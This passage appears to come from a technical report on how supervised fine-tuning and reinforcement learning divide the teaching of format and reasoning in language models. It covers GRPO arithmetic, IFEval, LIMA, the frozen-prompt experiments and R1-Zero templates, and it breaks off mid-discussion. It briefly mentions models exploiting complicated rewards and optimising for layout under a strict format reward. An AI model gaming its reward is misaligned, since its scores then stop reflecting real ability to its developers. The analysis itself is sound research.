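# Supervised fine-tuning for format, reinforcement learning for reasoning: how the two divide the work and trade off in language-model training

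## The two training methods and three meanings of "format"

Post-training is the work developers do on a large language model after it has learned to predict text and before people start to use it. Most of this work uses two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A widespread view is that SFT supplies the format of an answer and RL improves the reasoning behind it. Lambert (2025) comes close to this view in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert writes that with SFT "we teach formatting and form the base of instruction-following abilities", while RL on checkable problems "boosts performance on verifiable domains". Preference tuning, which sits between the two, moves a model's style towards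 answers that people like and is only a small part of this report.

### What each method optimises

Pretraining comes before either method. An optimiser adjusts the model's parameters over an enormous body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. In Lambert's example, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, while a fine-tuned model answers that it is Paris. The base model probably already contained the fact. Fine-tuning therefore seems to change the manner of an answer more than the knowledge behind it, and the first half of the slogan comes from that intuition.

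SFT needs a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts $x$, each with a reference response $y$ that a person or another model wrote. The loss is the negative log-probability of the reference response, which splits into one term per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[-\ln p_1 - \ln p_2 - \dots - \ln p_T\right], \qquad p_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the reference response, and $p_t$ is the probability that the model $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the $t$-th of them, given the prompt and the earlier reference tokens. A token assigned probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6. Pretraining uses the same loss on different data. In SFT, developers also usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write responses rather than user questions.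 The loss gives the same weight to the digit that answers a sum as to the word "therefore" before it. It also penalises a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference. During training, the model always continues a prefix that somebody else wrote, but in use it must continue from its own tokens, including any mistakes. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes SFT's tendency to compound errors to this mismatch.

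The kind of RL at issue here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, introduced for training in which a response earns a reward only if a program confirms that it is correct. That program is the verifier. For mathematics it may compare the final answer with a known one, and for code it may run tests. RLVR needs no reference response. The aim is to maximise the expected reward over the model's own output:

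$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

In the simplest case, $r$ is 1 if the verifier accepts the response and 0 otherwise. The learning is called "on-policy" because $y$ now comes from the model itself.

A bare score says little until there is something to compare it with. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of the experiments in this field, gets its comparison by sampling several responses, or rollouts, to the same prompt. Each rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ then receives an "advantage":

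$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model samples 16 rollouts and 4 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct rollouts and lowers it in the others. If only one rollout had been correct, its advantage would have been +3.87, so each correct rollout has a larger effect on the update when fewer are correct. To limit how far the model moves, the full objective clips how much an update can gain by changing a token's probability. It often also penalizes the KL divergence (a measure of how far the model's distribution over responses has moved) from a reference model. According to Lambert, many later reasoning models were trained without the KL penalty to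 let them explore further.

If all 16 rollouts succeed, or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Many developers therefore select problems before training that the starting model solves, say, 20 to 80% of the time.

SFT provides a much more detailed training signal than RLVR. A 500-token reference response gives SFT 500 targets, while a rollout of the same length gives RLVR only one score. GRPO then assigns the same advantage to every token in the rollout, whether it is part of a decisive step or filler, as *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) explains for 0/1 rewards. However, RLVR also teaches the model what to avoid, which SFT does not.

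Mathematically they are closer relatives than this suggests. Jiang and colleagues rewrite the SFT update as an RL update. For a reference response $y^*$,

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}\{y=y^*\}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

In this view, SFT is RL with an unusual reward. Only a response that exactly matches the reference is rewarded, and the reward is larger the less likely the model was to produce that response. Neither formula has a term for format or reasoning, so any difference between what SFT and RL teach must come from which responses are rewarded and whose responses the model learns from.

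### Three things people call format

Take a user who asks for the average speed of a train that covers 180 km in two and a half hours, and who wants a reply of at most thirty words, in English, with no commas. Suppose the model writes:

> Divide distance by time, 所以 180 ÷ 2.5 = 72, and the average speed is `\boxed{72}` km/h.

The sum is right. A verifier that looks for a number inside the typesetting command for a box finds 72 and gives the full reward, so the response passes on *answer format*, the machine-readable layout that a verifier or another program needs. The response only partly achieves *instruction compliance*, meeting the explicit constraints in the prompt, because it keeps to thirty words but contains two commas and a Chinese word. It also falls short on *readability*, whether a person can follow the response and the written reasoning, because a reader who doesn't know Chinese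 won't understand 所以 ("therefore").

Now suppose the model writes only "The train averages 72 km/h". This is readable and follows every instruction, but the same verifier gives it no reward because the answer isn't in a box. In a table of results, the model would appear unable to do the division.

The three meanings can overlap. Producing valid JSON is instruction compliance when a user asks for it and answer format when a program has to parse the result. The meanings still need separate names because a training step can fix one and damage another. Readability is the hardest to measure. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) measured it as the share of words in the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer) that were in the target language. This measure detects mixed languages but nothing else that makes prose hard to follow.

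### The yardsticks

The usual measure of reasoning is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled response is correct. A related measure is best@k, also written pass@k, the share of prompts on which at least one of $k$ samples is correct. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$ per sample, the chance of at least one success in $k$ samples is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Pass@1 and pass@k can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose a test has two problems. Model A solves each of them 30% of the time, while model B always solves one and never the other. B has the higher pass@1, at 50% to A's 30%, but with 16 samples per problem A reaches 99.7% and B stays at 50%. Much of the argument over RL is about this difference between the two measures. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies in which RL raised pass@1 but the base model caught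 up at large $k$, and others in which RL produced solutions absent from the base model.

The standard test of instruction compliance is IFEval. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with 541 prompts, built from 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as a word count, a ban on commas or output entirely in JSON. Prompt-level accuracy counts a prompt only if the response follows every instruction in it, while instruction-level accuracy counts each instruction separately. A response that follows two of three instructions therefore scores 0 on the first measure and two thirds on the second. Each measure has a strict and a loose version, which makes four scores in all. The loose version also accepts a response that passes after the program removes bold marks or an opening line such as "Sure, here it is:".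 In 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% on strict prompt-level accuracy and 85.4% on loose instruction-level accuracy, so IFEval figures from two papers are comparable only if both papers state which score they report.

By 2025 many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, some with as few as two billion parameters. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's 25 constraint types, and built IFBench, which has 58 new constraints in 300 prompts based on real user requests. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute such gaps to overfitting. Overfitting is likely a large part of the cause, but they also chose the new constraints to be difficult (one demands two declarative sentences for every question), so the gap reflects both.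 Researchers still use the two benchmarks together, as in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). Neither benchmark's constraint check covers whether the response does what the user asked, so an off-topic response can pass.

### Where the slogan came from

The best-known version of the idea that fine-tuning mostly teaches format comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 prompts and responses, without RL. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and in 65% of cases when the comparison was with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RL from human feedback. *LIMA* presents these results as strong support for its "superficial alignment hypothesis". This hypothesis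 is that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

The weak point is the use of side-by-side preference as the measure, because it can reward a chatty manner over a correct answer. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of the Llama-3 8B base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. When tested on such problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, judging the same answers with LIMA's own comparison prompt, preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time. When Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the errors by type, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 training examples,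 while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. This supports the hypothesis's claim that models pick up a format quickly, but counts against the idea that format is all SFT has to teach.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) later tried to rescue the hypothesis by redefining it in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They object that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "format" well enough to test the original claim, so they instead measure the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of their tasks, which included mathematics, translation and instruction following. Adaptation can therefore be small, but it need not be a change of format, since a program that small might instead switch on a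 way of reasoning that the base model rarely uses.

Two papers from January 2025 framed the current debate. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) called LIMA-style fine-tuning a "format teacher" and reported that SFT stabilised a model's output, while what the model learned through RL carried over when the rules changed. In the other, the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI applied RL directly to a base model, and pass@1 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for DeepSeek-R1 the company added a small SFT stage, a "cold start", before RL.

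I think much of the slogan's apparent support comes from treating these as two demonstrations of one fact.

 

SFT fixed a different problem in each case. The base model that Chu and colleagues used produced rambling output, so the verifier could not extract an answer to score. They describe this as poor instruction following, but RL was missing a consistent answer format. DeepSeek's base model produced enough scorable answers from the start, and the cold start addressed readability. IFEval measures neither problem.

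Inside the slogan there are five causal claims, and any of them could fail while others hold:

1. SFT teaches format, in the sense that the model can then produce it on tasks and prompts unlike the training examples.
2. RL needs that format in place first, because a verifier cannot reward an answer it cannot find.
3. RL is what improves reasoning, and SFT could not have done as much.
4. RL for reasoning erodes formatting, chiefly instruction compliance and readability.
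5. SFT limits reasoning: a model that has learned to imitate fixed responses gains less from the RL that follows.

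## How supervised fine-tuning teaches a format, and when the format is brittle

A model picks up the layout of its SFT examples within the first few hundred updates. The claim that SFT teaches format requires more than that, because the model must still be able to use a different layout when a prompt asks for one. The evidence for quick learning concerns answer format. The tests with changed prompts check a narrow kind of instruction compliance, namely whether the model uses the rules and vocabulary that the prompt defines.

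### Why layout comes first

Suppose every response in an SFT dataset is a JSON object with the field name "formula", and each update averages the gradients of 128 examples. Every example raises the probability of the same brace and field name in the same place, so these contributions add up. The numbers inside the formula vary with the prompt, so the gradients for those numbers partly cancel.

Layout tokens, such as an opening brace, also soon have almost no influence on training updates, because the model quickly learns to predict them. For a reference token with probability $p$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the token's logit (the raw score behind the probability) is $p-1$. That is −0.9 when the model gives the token a 10% chance and −0.01 at 99%.

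Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, measured this on mT5 XXL, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, answering only "True" or "False". They then shuffled the labels at random, so that the answers were still "True" or "False" but no longer depended on the question. A gradient computed on the shuffled data can therefore teach only the format. At the first step, this gradient had a cosine similarity of almost 1 with the gradient on the real data, meaning that the two pointed in nearly the same direction. By step 400, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2.

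The model also used the format on tasks where it made no sense. After 300 steps, it answered 90% of trivia questions with "True" or "False", although each prompt contained an example of a proper answer. After 500 steps, it did the same for more than 99% of requests for a German translation.

The shuffling trick can also sort individual tokens. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, took 1% of a dataset of tool-use examples, paired each prompt with the wrong response, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on the result. They classed a token as boilerplate if its loss fell in this copy, since that meant the token didn't depend on the prompt. In the function name `smart_phones_for_amazon_api_v2`, the method marked only `smart_phones` as reasoning. They then retrained the model with extra weight on whichever group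 had the higher loss, usually the reasoning tokens. Llama 3 8B's average over four tool-use benchmarks rose from 52.5 with ordinary SFT to 59.3, so ordinary SFT had evidently failed to teach some of the reasoning in its training data.

In long chains of thought, most tokens are easy for the model to predict even before fine-tuning. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on solutions to mathematics problems written by DeepSeek-R1. Before training, about 55% of the tokens had a loss below 0.1, which means the model gave them a probability above 90%. Training raised that share to about 75%. Among the tenth of tokens with the highest loss, the most common were words that steer an argument, such as "Perhaps", "Another" and "Now". Training reduced the average loss of such words from 3.5 to 1.5. SFT therefore keeps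 teaching the model something after the layout is in place, since these words aren't layout in the way that braces and field names are.

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) tracks a model during SFT on a card game in which it must combine four cards to make 24. The researchers tested checkpoints from throughout training on both the training rule and a changed rule for the face cards. The format loss levelled off by checkpoint 50. Accuracy under the changed rule kept rising until about checkpoint 140, which they attribute to better arithmetic, and then fell while accuracy under the training rule continued to improve.

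### Layout and content in document parsing

In document parsing, a model reads the image of a page and writes its contents as Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, tables and formulas. The task suits a comparison of SFT and RL because the output contains both layout and content, and a model can get one right and the other wrong. Jiang, Ji and colleagues compared the two methods on this task in *Dissecting Post-Training* (ICML 2026). SFT had a negligible effect on quality, especially on complex tables and formulas, while RL improved it substantially.

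*Dissecting Post-Training* bases its explanation on entropy, the uncertainty about which token comes next. In the table row `| 2019 | 4.7 | 318 |`, the vertical bars are nearly certain once the row has begun, and SFT learns them well. The figures depend on what is printed on the page, and SFT struggles with them. RL improves them because its reward depends on the accuracy of the finished output.

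Suppose a model reads each cell of a 100-cell table correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. It then gets the whole table right only 37% of the time. A reward that compares whole tables penalises these failures, but they barely raise the SFT loss, which is averaged over tokens.

*Infinity Parser* (2025) reports the same pattern of errors as *Dissecting Post-Training*. In its side-by-side examples, SFT improved section headers and general layout, but the model still got symbols wrong and repeated passages. The version trained with RL, whose reward took layout into account, gave the most accurate output. SFT is poorly suited to correcting repetition because the model never trains on its own output. In the *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026), SFT likewise supplies broad coverage and a consistent format, and RL then trains the model on hard pages with rewards for text, formulas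 and tables. *Reading or Reasoning?* (2026) also puts SFT first, with 566,000 examples.

The evidence that SFT adds little overall is weaker. In the *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026), SFT brought large gains over the pretrained model at both sizes tested, and RL added less. For the smaller model, RL raised the score on olmOCR-Bench, a test of document reading, from 85.5 to 86.0, and on DocLayNet, a layout test, from 63.3 to 65.0. How much SFT adds probably depends on how well the starting model already writes the required notation. The parsing evidence therefore supports the view that SFT and RL are good at different things, but not a fixed ranking of how much each contributes.

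### When the rules in the prompt change

A parser always writes the same notation, so none of this tests whether a fine-tuned model can switch to another. Chu and colleagues tested that with Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, on two tasks whose rules appear in the prompt. In the card game, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, navigating city streets, the model gave its turns as compass directions such as "northwest" in training, but had to choose from "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right" in the test. Each task had a text version and an image version.

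Because RL failed when it started from the base model, Chu and colleagues first ran SFT to get a common starting checkpoint, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal computation. They ran a second set of tests that kept the rules but changed the images. A model trained on black cards had to read red ones, and a model trained on New York streets had to navigate other cities.

| Test (%) | Common start | After more SFT | After RL |
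|---|---|---|---|
| New rule, card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New rule, card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New rule, navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New rule, navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| New images, card game | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New images, navigation | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The figures for navigation with new rules measure the share of single steps that were correct. Getting one step right is much easier than completing a route. In the image version, neither method completed more than 1% of routes under the new rule.

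The text navigation result is the most dramatic and the most informative about format. At the shared starting point, the model already chose the right relative direction four times out of five, and further SFT removed that ability. In one failure that Chu and colleagues print, the route instruction was to turn right to face northwest, and the prompt permitted only relative turns, but the model answered `turn_direction(northwest)`. That is the correct heading in the training vocabulary, so a score near zero doesn't mean that the model could no longer work out which way to turn.

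The card-game results are harder to interpret because the changes are small and the gain from RL depended on how many attempts the model had. In a separate experiment on the text version, RL improved accuracy under the new rule by 6.0 points when the model could revise its answer over ten rounds of feedback, but by only 0.5 points with a single round. The example prompt that Chu and colleagues print for the new rule also contradicts itself. It gives the face cards as 11, 12 and 13, and then as 10 in the output template. If the test prompts contained the same contradiction, a model that kept to the old rule was following part of its instructions.

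The tests with new images don't involve a new format, yet SFT did worse there too. The drop in navigation is tiny, since the percentages match 3 successes out of 18 routes at the start, 2 after SFT and 14 after RL. In the card game, the model got worse at recognising cards as SFT went on. Chu and colleagues suspect that SFT overfits to the many reasoning tokens at the expense of the few that name the cards. If so, the imbalance between frequent and rare tokens can hurt perception as well as reasoning.

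*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that SFT transfers weakly to new images because it trains on examples that are too hard. Lu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each training example and called it hard if all eight were wrong. GRPO learns nothing from such examples, but SFT learns from them like any other. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on hard image-classification examples, accuracy rose by 7.1 points on the ordinary test but fell by 14.1 points on artistic renditions of the same objects. When they used examples that the model sometimes got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the ordinary test and 1.4 points on the artistic renditions.

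Chu and colleagues tested whether the data were the cause by repeating SFT on the text card game with more varied examples, including failed attempts and feedback from the verifier. Accuracy under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that memorisation comes from the nature of SFT rather than from its data. However, the added variety was only in the attempts, and the card rule stayed the same throughout. A model can ignore a rule that never changes without raising its training loss.

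### Frozen prompts

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, built their study on that possibility. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them. For Sokoban they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,981 positions, each paired with the best next move. Every training prompt called the moves "Up", "Down", "Left" and "Right". The test prompts renamed them, for example as the numbers 1 to 4.

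Consider this position, where P is the player, X the box, O the target and # a wall:

```
# # # # # #
# . . O . #
# . . X . #
# . . P . #
# . . . . #
# # # # # #
```

One upward push solves the puzzle. The prompt defines 1 as up, 2 as down, 3 as left and 4 as right, so the correct answer is "1". The fine-tuned model writes "Up", which an ordinary test counts as a failure, just as it would count a move into a wall.

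Lin and colleagues used a validity measure to separate the two kinds of failure. In Sokoban, an answer is valid if it uses the vocabulary defined in the prompt, even if the move is bad. "Up" is invalid here, while "3" would be valid but useless. In the card game, a valid answer is a legal formula that uses the stated face-card values. Validity was high early in SFT and then fell quickly, so the models could follow the new definitions at first but lost that ability during training.

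To find out what the models were doing when validity was low, Lin and colleagues built "fake environments", which pair the new prompt with the old scoring. In the position above, the prompt still defines 1 as up, but the program accepts only the four training words. "Up" therefore pushes the box onto the target, and a model that followed the prompt and wrote "1" would fail. Qwen solved 98% of puzzles with the training prompt, none with renamed moves, and 93% in the fake environment. Llama's figures were 92%, 0% and 90%. Both models could still plan, but they answered as though the prompt hadn't changed.

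Llama showed the same pattern in the card game, scoring 71% under the training rule, 0% when face cards counted as 5, and 68% in the fake environment. Qwen was the exception, scoring 23% when face cards counted as 5 and only 1% in the fake environment, so its errors need another explanation.

Lin and colleagues call their account the frozen-prompt hypothesis. In the Sokoban data, the definitions stay the same while the grid changes from example to example, so the model can minimise its loss by learning which word goes with which grid, without using the definitions. To prevent this, they drew four random words for each training example and defined them in the prompt as the four moves. If "tulip" means up in one prompt and "ledger" means up in the next, the model can predict the answer only by using the definitions. In the card game, they varied the values of the face cards in a similar way.

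They also tried SFT on worked reasoning instead of bare answers and tested both kinds of training on harder puzzles. The table gives the results for Qwen, with RL for comparison.

| Training (success, %) | Sokoban, training prompt | Sokoban, moves named 1–4 | Sokoban, two boxes | Cards, training rule | Cards, J=Q=K=5 | Cards, J=11, Q=12, K=13 | Cards, numbers 14–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
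| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 35 | 61 | 23 | 6 | 2 |
| Answers only, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 33 | 78 | 71 | 7 | 3 |
| Chain of thought | 100 | 80 | 57 | 95 | 90 | 86 | 80 |
| Chain of thought, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 58 | 96 | 93 | 89 | 84 |
| RL | 90 | 69 | 36 | 93 | 80 | 80 | 69 |

Training on varied prompts with the same SFT loss raised the success rate on Sokoban with numbered moves from 0% to 89%. Success in the fake environment dropped to zero, as expected under the hypothesis. These results are strong evidence against the idea that SFT inherently ties a model to one set of instructions.

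Lin and colleagues go further and write that varied prompts resolve the failures that Chu and colleagues reported. Their own results don't fully support this. On the card rule that Chu and colleagues tested (J=11, Q=12, K=13), varied prompts raised Qwen's score only from 6% to 7%, probably because no training example contained a number above 10. A model can correctly read that a king counts as 13 and still fail to make 24 with it. So the card-game experiment by Chu and colleagues tested both following a new instruction and doing unfamiliar arithmetic at once.

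Training on chain-of-thought examples improved Qwen's arithmetic, bringing it to 86% on that rule and 80% on cards numbered 14 to 19. Qwen also got better at Sokoban with two boxes. Written steps give the model a procedure it can apply to new numbers, whereas a bare answer gives it only the result. Chain-of-thought examples helped less with unfamiliar vocabulary. When the prompt named the moves with an arbitrary mix of symbols (\*, &, 1 and M), Qwen trained on chains of thought solved 22% of puzzles, and varied prompts raised that to 100%. Even with both chain-of-thought examples and varied prompts, Qwen stayed below 30% on the hardest card puzzles, which had five cards instead of four.

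These results are weaker evidence for SFT over RL than they appear. Lin and colleagues took the chains of thought from another model, Qwen3-8B, which they had trained with RL on each task, and kept only its correct solutions. The SFT model therefore learned from the output of RL. The RL baseline was also weak in places. Llama trained with RL solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles, even with the training prompt. The comparison also covers only two tasks and two models.

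### What survives fine-tuning

Other repairs limit how far SFT can change the model. Lin and colleagues added a penalty on the distance between the model's parameters and their starting values. With the penalty at its strongest setting, Llama solved 62% of Sokoban puzzles with numbered moves, up from zero, but its success with the training prompt fell from 92% to 77%. Training on varied prompts produced higher success rates in both cases.

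Wang and colleagues instead tried to store the format outside the model. They first froze the model and trained a "soft prompt", a short sequence of adjustable vectors placed before the input, which captured most of the format. Then they fine-tuned the model with the soft prompt attached, and removed the prompt for tasks that needed a different kind of answer. In one example, where the task was to summarise a report on a Grand Prix, the ordinary fine-tuned model answered "True", while the model trained with the soft prompt wrote that Lewis Hamilton had won the Italian Grand Prix.

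A loss similar to the one on the artificial puzzles with renamed moves also appears with ordinary training data. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on Open-R1, a public collection of worked reasoning. Between an early checkpoint and the end of SFT, the model's average on mathematics and science tests rose from 59.7 to 62.5, while its IFEval score fell from 61.4 to 52.1. A 3-billion-parameter version lost 7 points on IFEval. Jin and colleagues had picked the early checkpoint for its high average on a group of benchmarks that includes IFEval, which somewhat exaggerates the drop, but the direction matches the puzzle results. SFT reliably preserves the format that its examples share. The model could usually adopt a different format before SFT, but it keeps that ability only if the training data continue to use it or training stops before it is lost.

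## Why reinforcement learning needs readable answers, and how much of its gain is learning to give them

A format that breaks when the prompt changes may still be good enough to start RL, because RL needs only one thing from it: the verifier must be able to find an answer to score. "Format" in this section means answer format, and a response is "readable" if the verifier can extract an answer from it, whether or not a person could follow the reasoning. If the verifier accepts only correct answers, a model's measured accuracy is a product of two factors:

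$$P(\text{scored correct}) = P(\text{readable}) \times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{readable})$$

Only the second factor has to do with reasoning, but a rise in either one looks the same in a table of results.

Suppose a base model is right 30% of the time when its answer is readable, and GRPO samples 8 independent rollouts per prompt. The model learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails.

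| Readable responses | Rollouts that earn the reward | Groups of 8 with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 10% | 3% | 22% |
| 50% | 15% | 73% |
| 95% | 28.5% | 93% |

In the first row, 19 out of 20 groups are wasted computation. From the first row to the last, measured accuracy rises from 0.6% to 28.5%, although the reasoning does not change.

Early in training, a reward for correct answers acts as a format reward, provided that the model produces the format often enough to get started. The same numbers can illustrate this, assuming that layout has no bearing on whether the reasoning is right. Every rewarded rollout is both readable and correctly reasoned. When 2% of responses are readable, only 1.4% of unrewarded rollouts are readable, while about 30% reason correctly, so layout is the main difference between success and failure. When 95% are readable, 93% of unrewarded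 rollouts have the right layout but only 2% reason correctly, so the update now favours better reasoning.

Real prompts vary in difficulty, and a weak model may finish its answers mainly on the easy ones. If so, its accuracy on readable answers at the start of training overestimates how well it reasons.

### Starting without SFT

Chu and colleagues tried RL without SFT on the text version of their card game, and every run failed to improve. The prompt asked for a JSON object containing the cards, their values and a formula. In the failed response they show, the base model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, proposed a brute-force search, started writing a Python program, and ran out of context before finishing it.

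Chu and colleagues used a reward with intermediate levels that might have helped. A formula that made 24 earned 5 points, a legal formula with the wrong total −1, one that used the wrong numbers −2, and other illegal formulas −3. A model that sometimes produced a legal formula could have learned from the difference between −3 and −1, but a model that wrote only unfinished programs had no such difference to learn from. They trained with PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average, but identical rewards are no more informative in PPO than in GRPO.

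The paper's wording varies on how much this result proves about SFT. The abstract in the conference proceedings calls SFT "essential for effective RL training", while the revised abstract calls it "still helpful". The body of the paper is more precise, saying that SFT is needed only when the starting model does not follow instructions. It adds that the result does not contradict DeepSeek's success without SFT, because the two teams used different base models.

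The base model is the first of three differences. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with RL alone, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which could already solve some competition problems in a form that the verifier could score. The second difference is the template, the fixed text that surrounds each question. The template printed in *DeepSeek-R1* describes a conversation in which an assistant first thinks inside one pair of tags and then answers inside another, and it stops where the assistant's turn begins. A tagged answer is a natural continuation of that text. Chu and colleagues' prompt was instead a long list of instructions, which a base model hasn't been trained to follow.

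The third difference is the reward. DeepSeek-AI added a format reward, for putting the reasoning inside its tags, to the accuracy reward and weighted the two equally. Suppose none of 8 rollouts is correct but 2 have the tags. An accuracy reward alone gives no signal for this group. With the format reward, the tagged rollouts get an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, so the model learns the layout before it has solved anything. If having the tags is enough to make an answer readable, then in the 2% case above, 15% of groups provide a signal with the format reward, compared with 5% with the accuracy reward alone.

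Of the three, the format reward seems the easiest to do without. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) left it out. Its verifier compared the text between the answer tags with the known answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With a suitable prompt, the base model already produced well-formed responses with high probability, and the correctness reward soon reinforced them, as expected from the arithmetic above. More complicated rewards were unnecessary in preliminary experiments, and the model could have exploited them.

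A strict format reward can do harm. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of RL on many open base models, compared a reward for correctness alone with one that also gave −1 to any response in the wrong layout. Under the strict reward, the model optimized for layout, never learned to answer correctly, and eventually collapsed. The strict reward ranks a correct answer in the wrong layout at the bottom of the group, and many base models produce a lot of such answers early on. DeepSeek's summed reward gives the same answer 1 point out of 2, as long as the verifier can still find it, which is as much as a wrong answer in the right tags gets. The difference is in this ranking and not in the minus sign, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so a penalty of 1 for bad layout has the same effect as a bonus of 1 for good layout. *SimpleRL-Zoo* recommends keeping answers checkable and otherwise leaving the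 model free to explore.

So RL needs some readable answers at the start, and SFT is one of several ways to get them. A developer can check before training whether a particular base model needs SFT. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran this check on six base models with 500 mathematics problems. They first had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and the R1-Zero template made the DeepSeek models and Llama-3.1-8B answer more often. They then sampled eight responses per problem with each model's best template. All six models, including Llama, produced enough correct answers for RL to have something to reward. Llama-3.1-8B belongs to the same family as the model in the failed card-game runs, so those failures were probably due as much to the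 prompt and the JSON requirement as to the model.

### The same weights, four scores

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models did best in that test, answering every question when given no template. Liu and colleagues then scored one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition-style problems. They did no training and changed only the text around the question.

| Prompt | MATH-500 accuracy (%) |
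|---|---|
| R1-Zero template | 0.0 |
| Qwen's own template | 50.6 |
| Four worked examples | 61.6 |
| The bare question | 69.0 |

Any of these figures could be the baseline in a paper about RL. A team that starts from the R1-Zero template will see an enormous gain once the model has learned to use the template. Liu and colleagues say that a mismatch between model and template destroys reasoning ability, which RL then reconstructs.

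They suspect that Qwen's developers included questions joined to their answers in the pretraining text. That would make these "base" models resemble models that have been through SFT, so the many small-scale replications of R1-Zero on Qwen would be weak evidence about whether RL can work without SFT.

### A reward for any answer at all

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, copied until it filled each batch. The problem asks for a wind speed, given the pressure on a sail. The model could already do every step reliably except the last, taking the cube root of 2048, and the training label was slightly wrong (12.8 instead of 12.7). Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 36.0% to 72.8%, compared with 73.6% after training on 1,209 problems. Such a large gain from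 one problem raises the question of how much of it was format learning.

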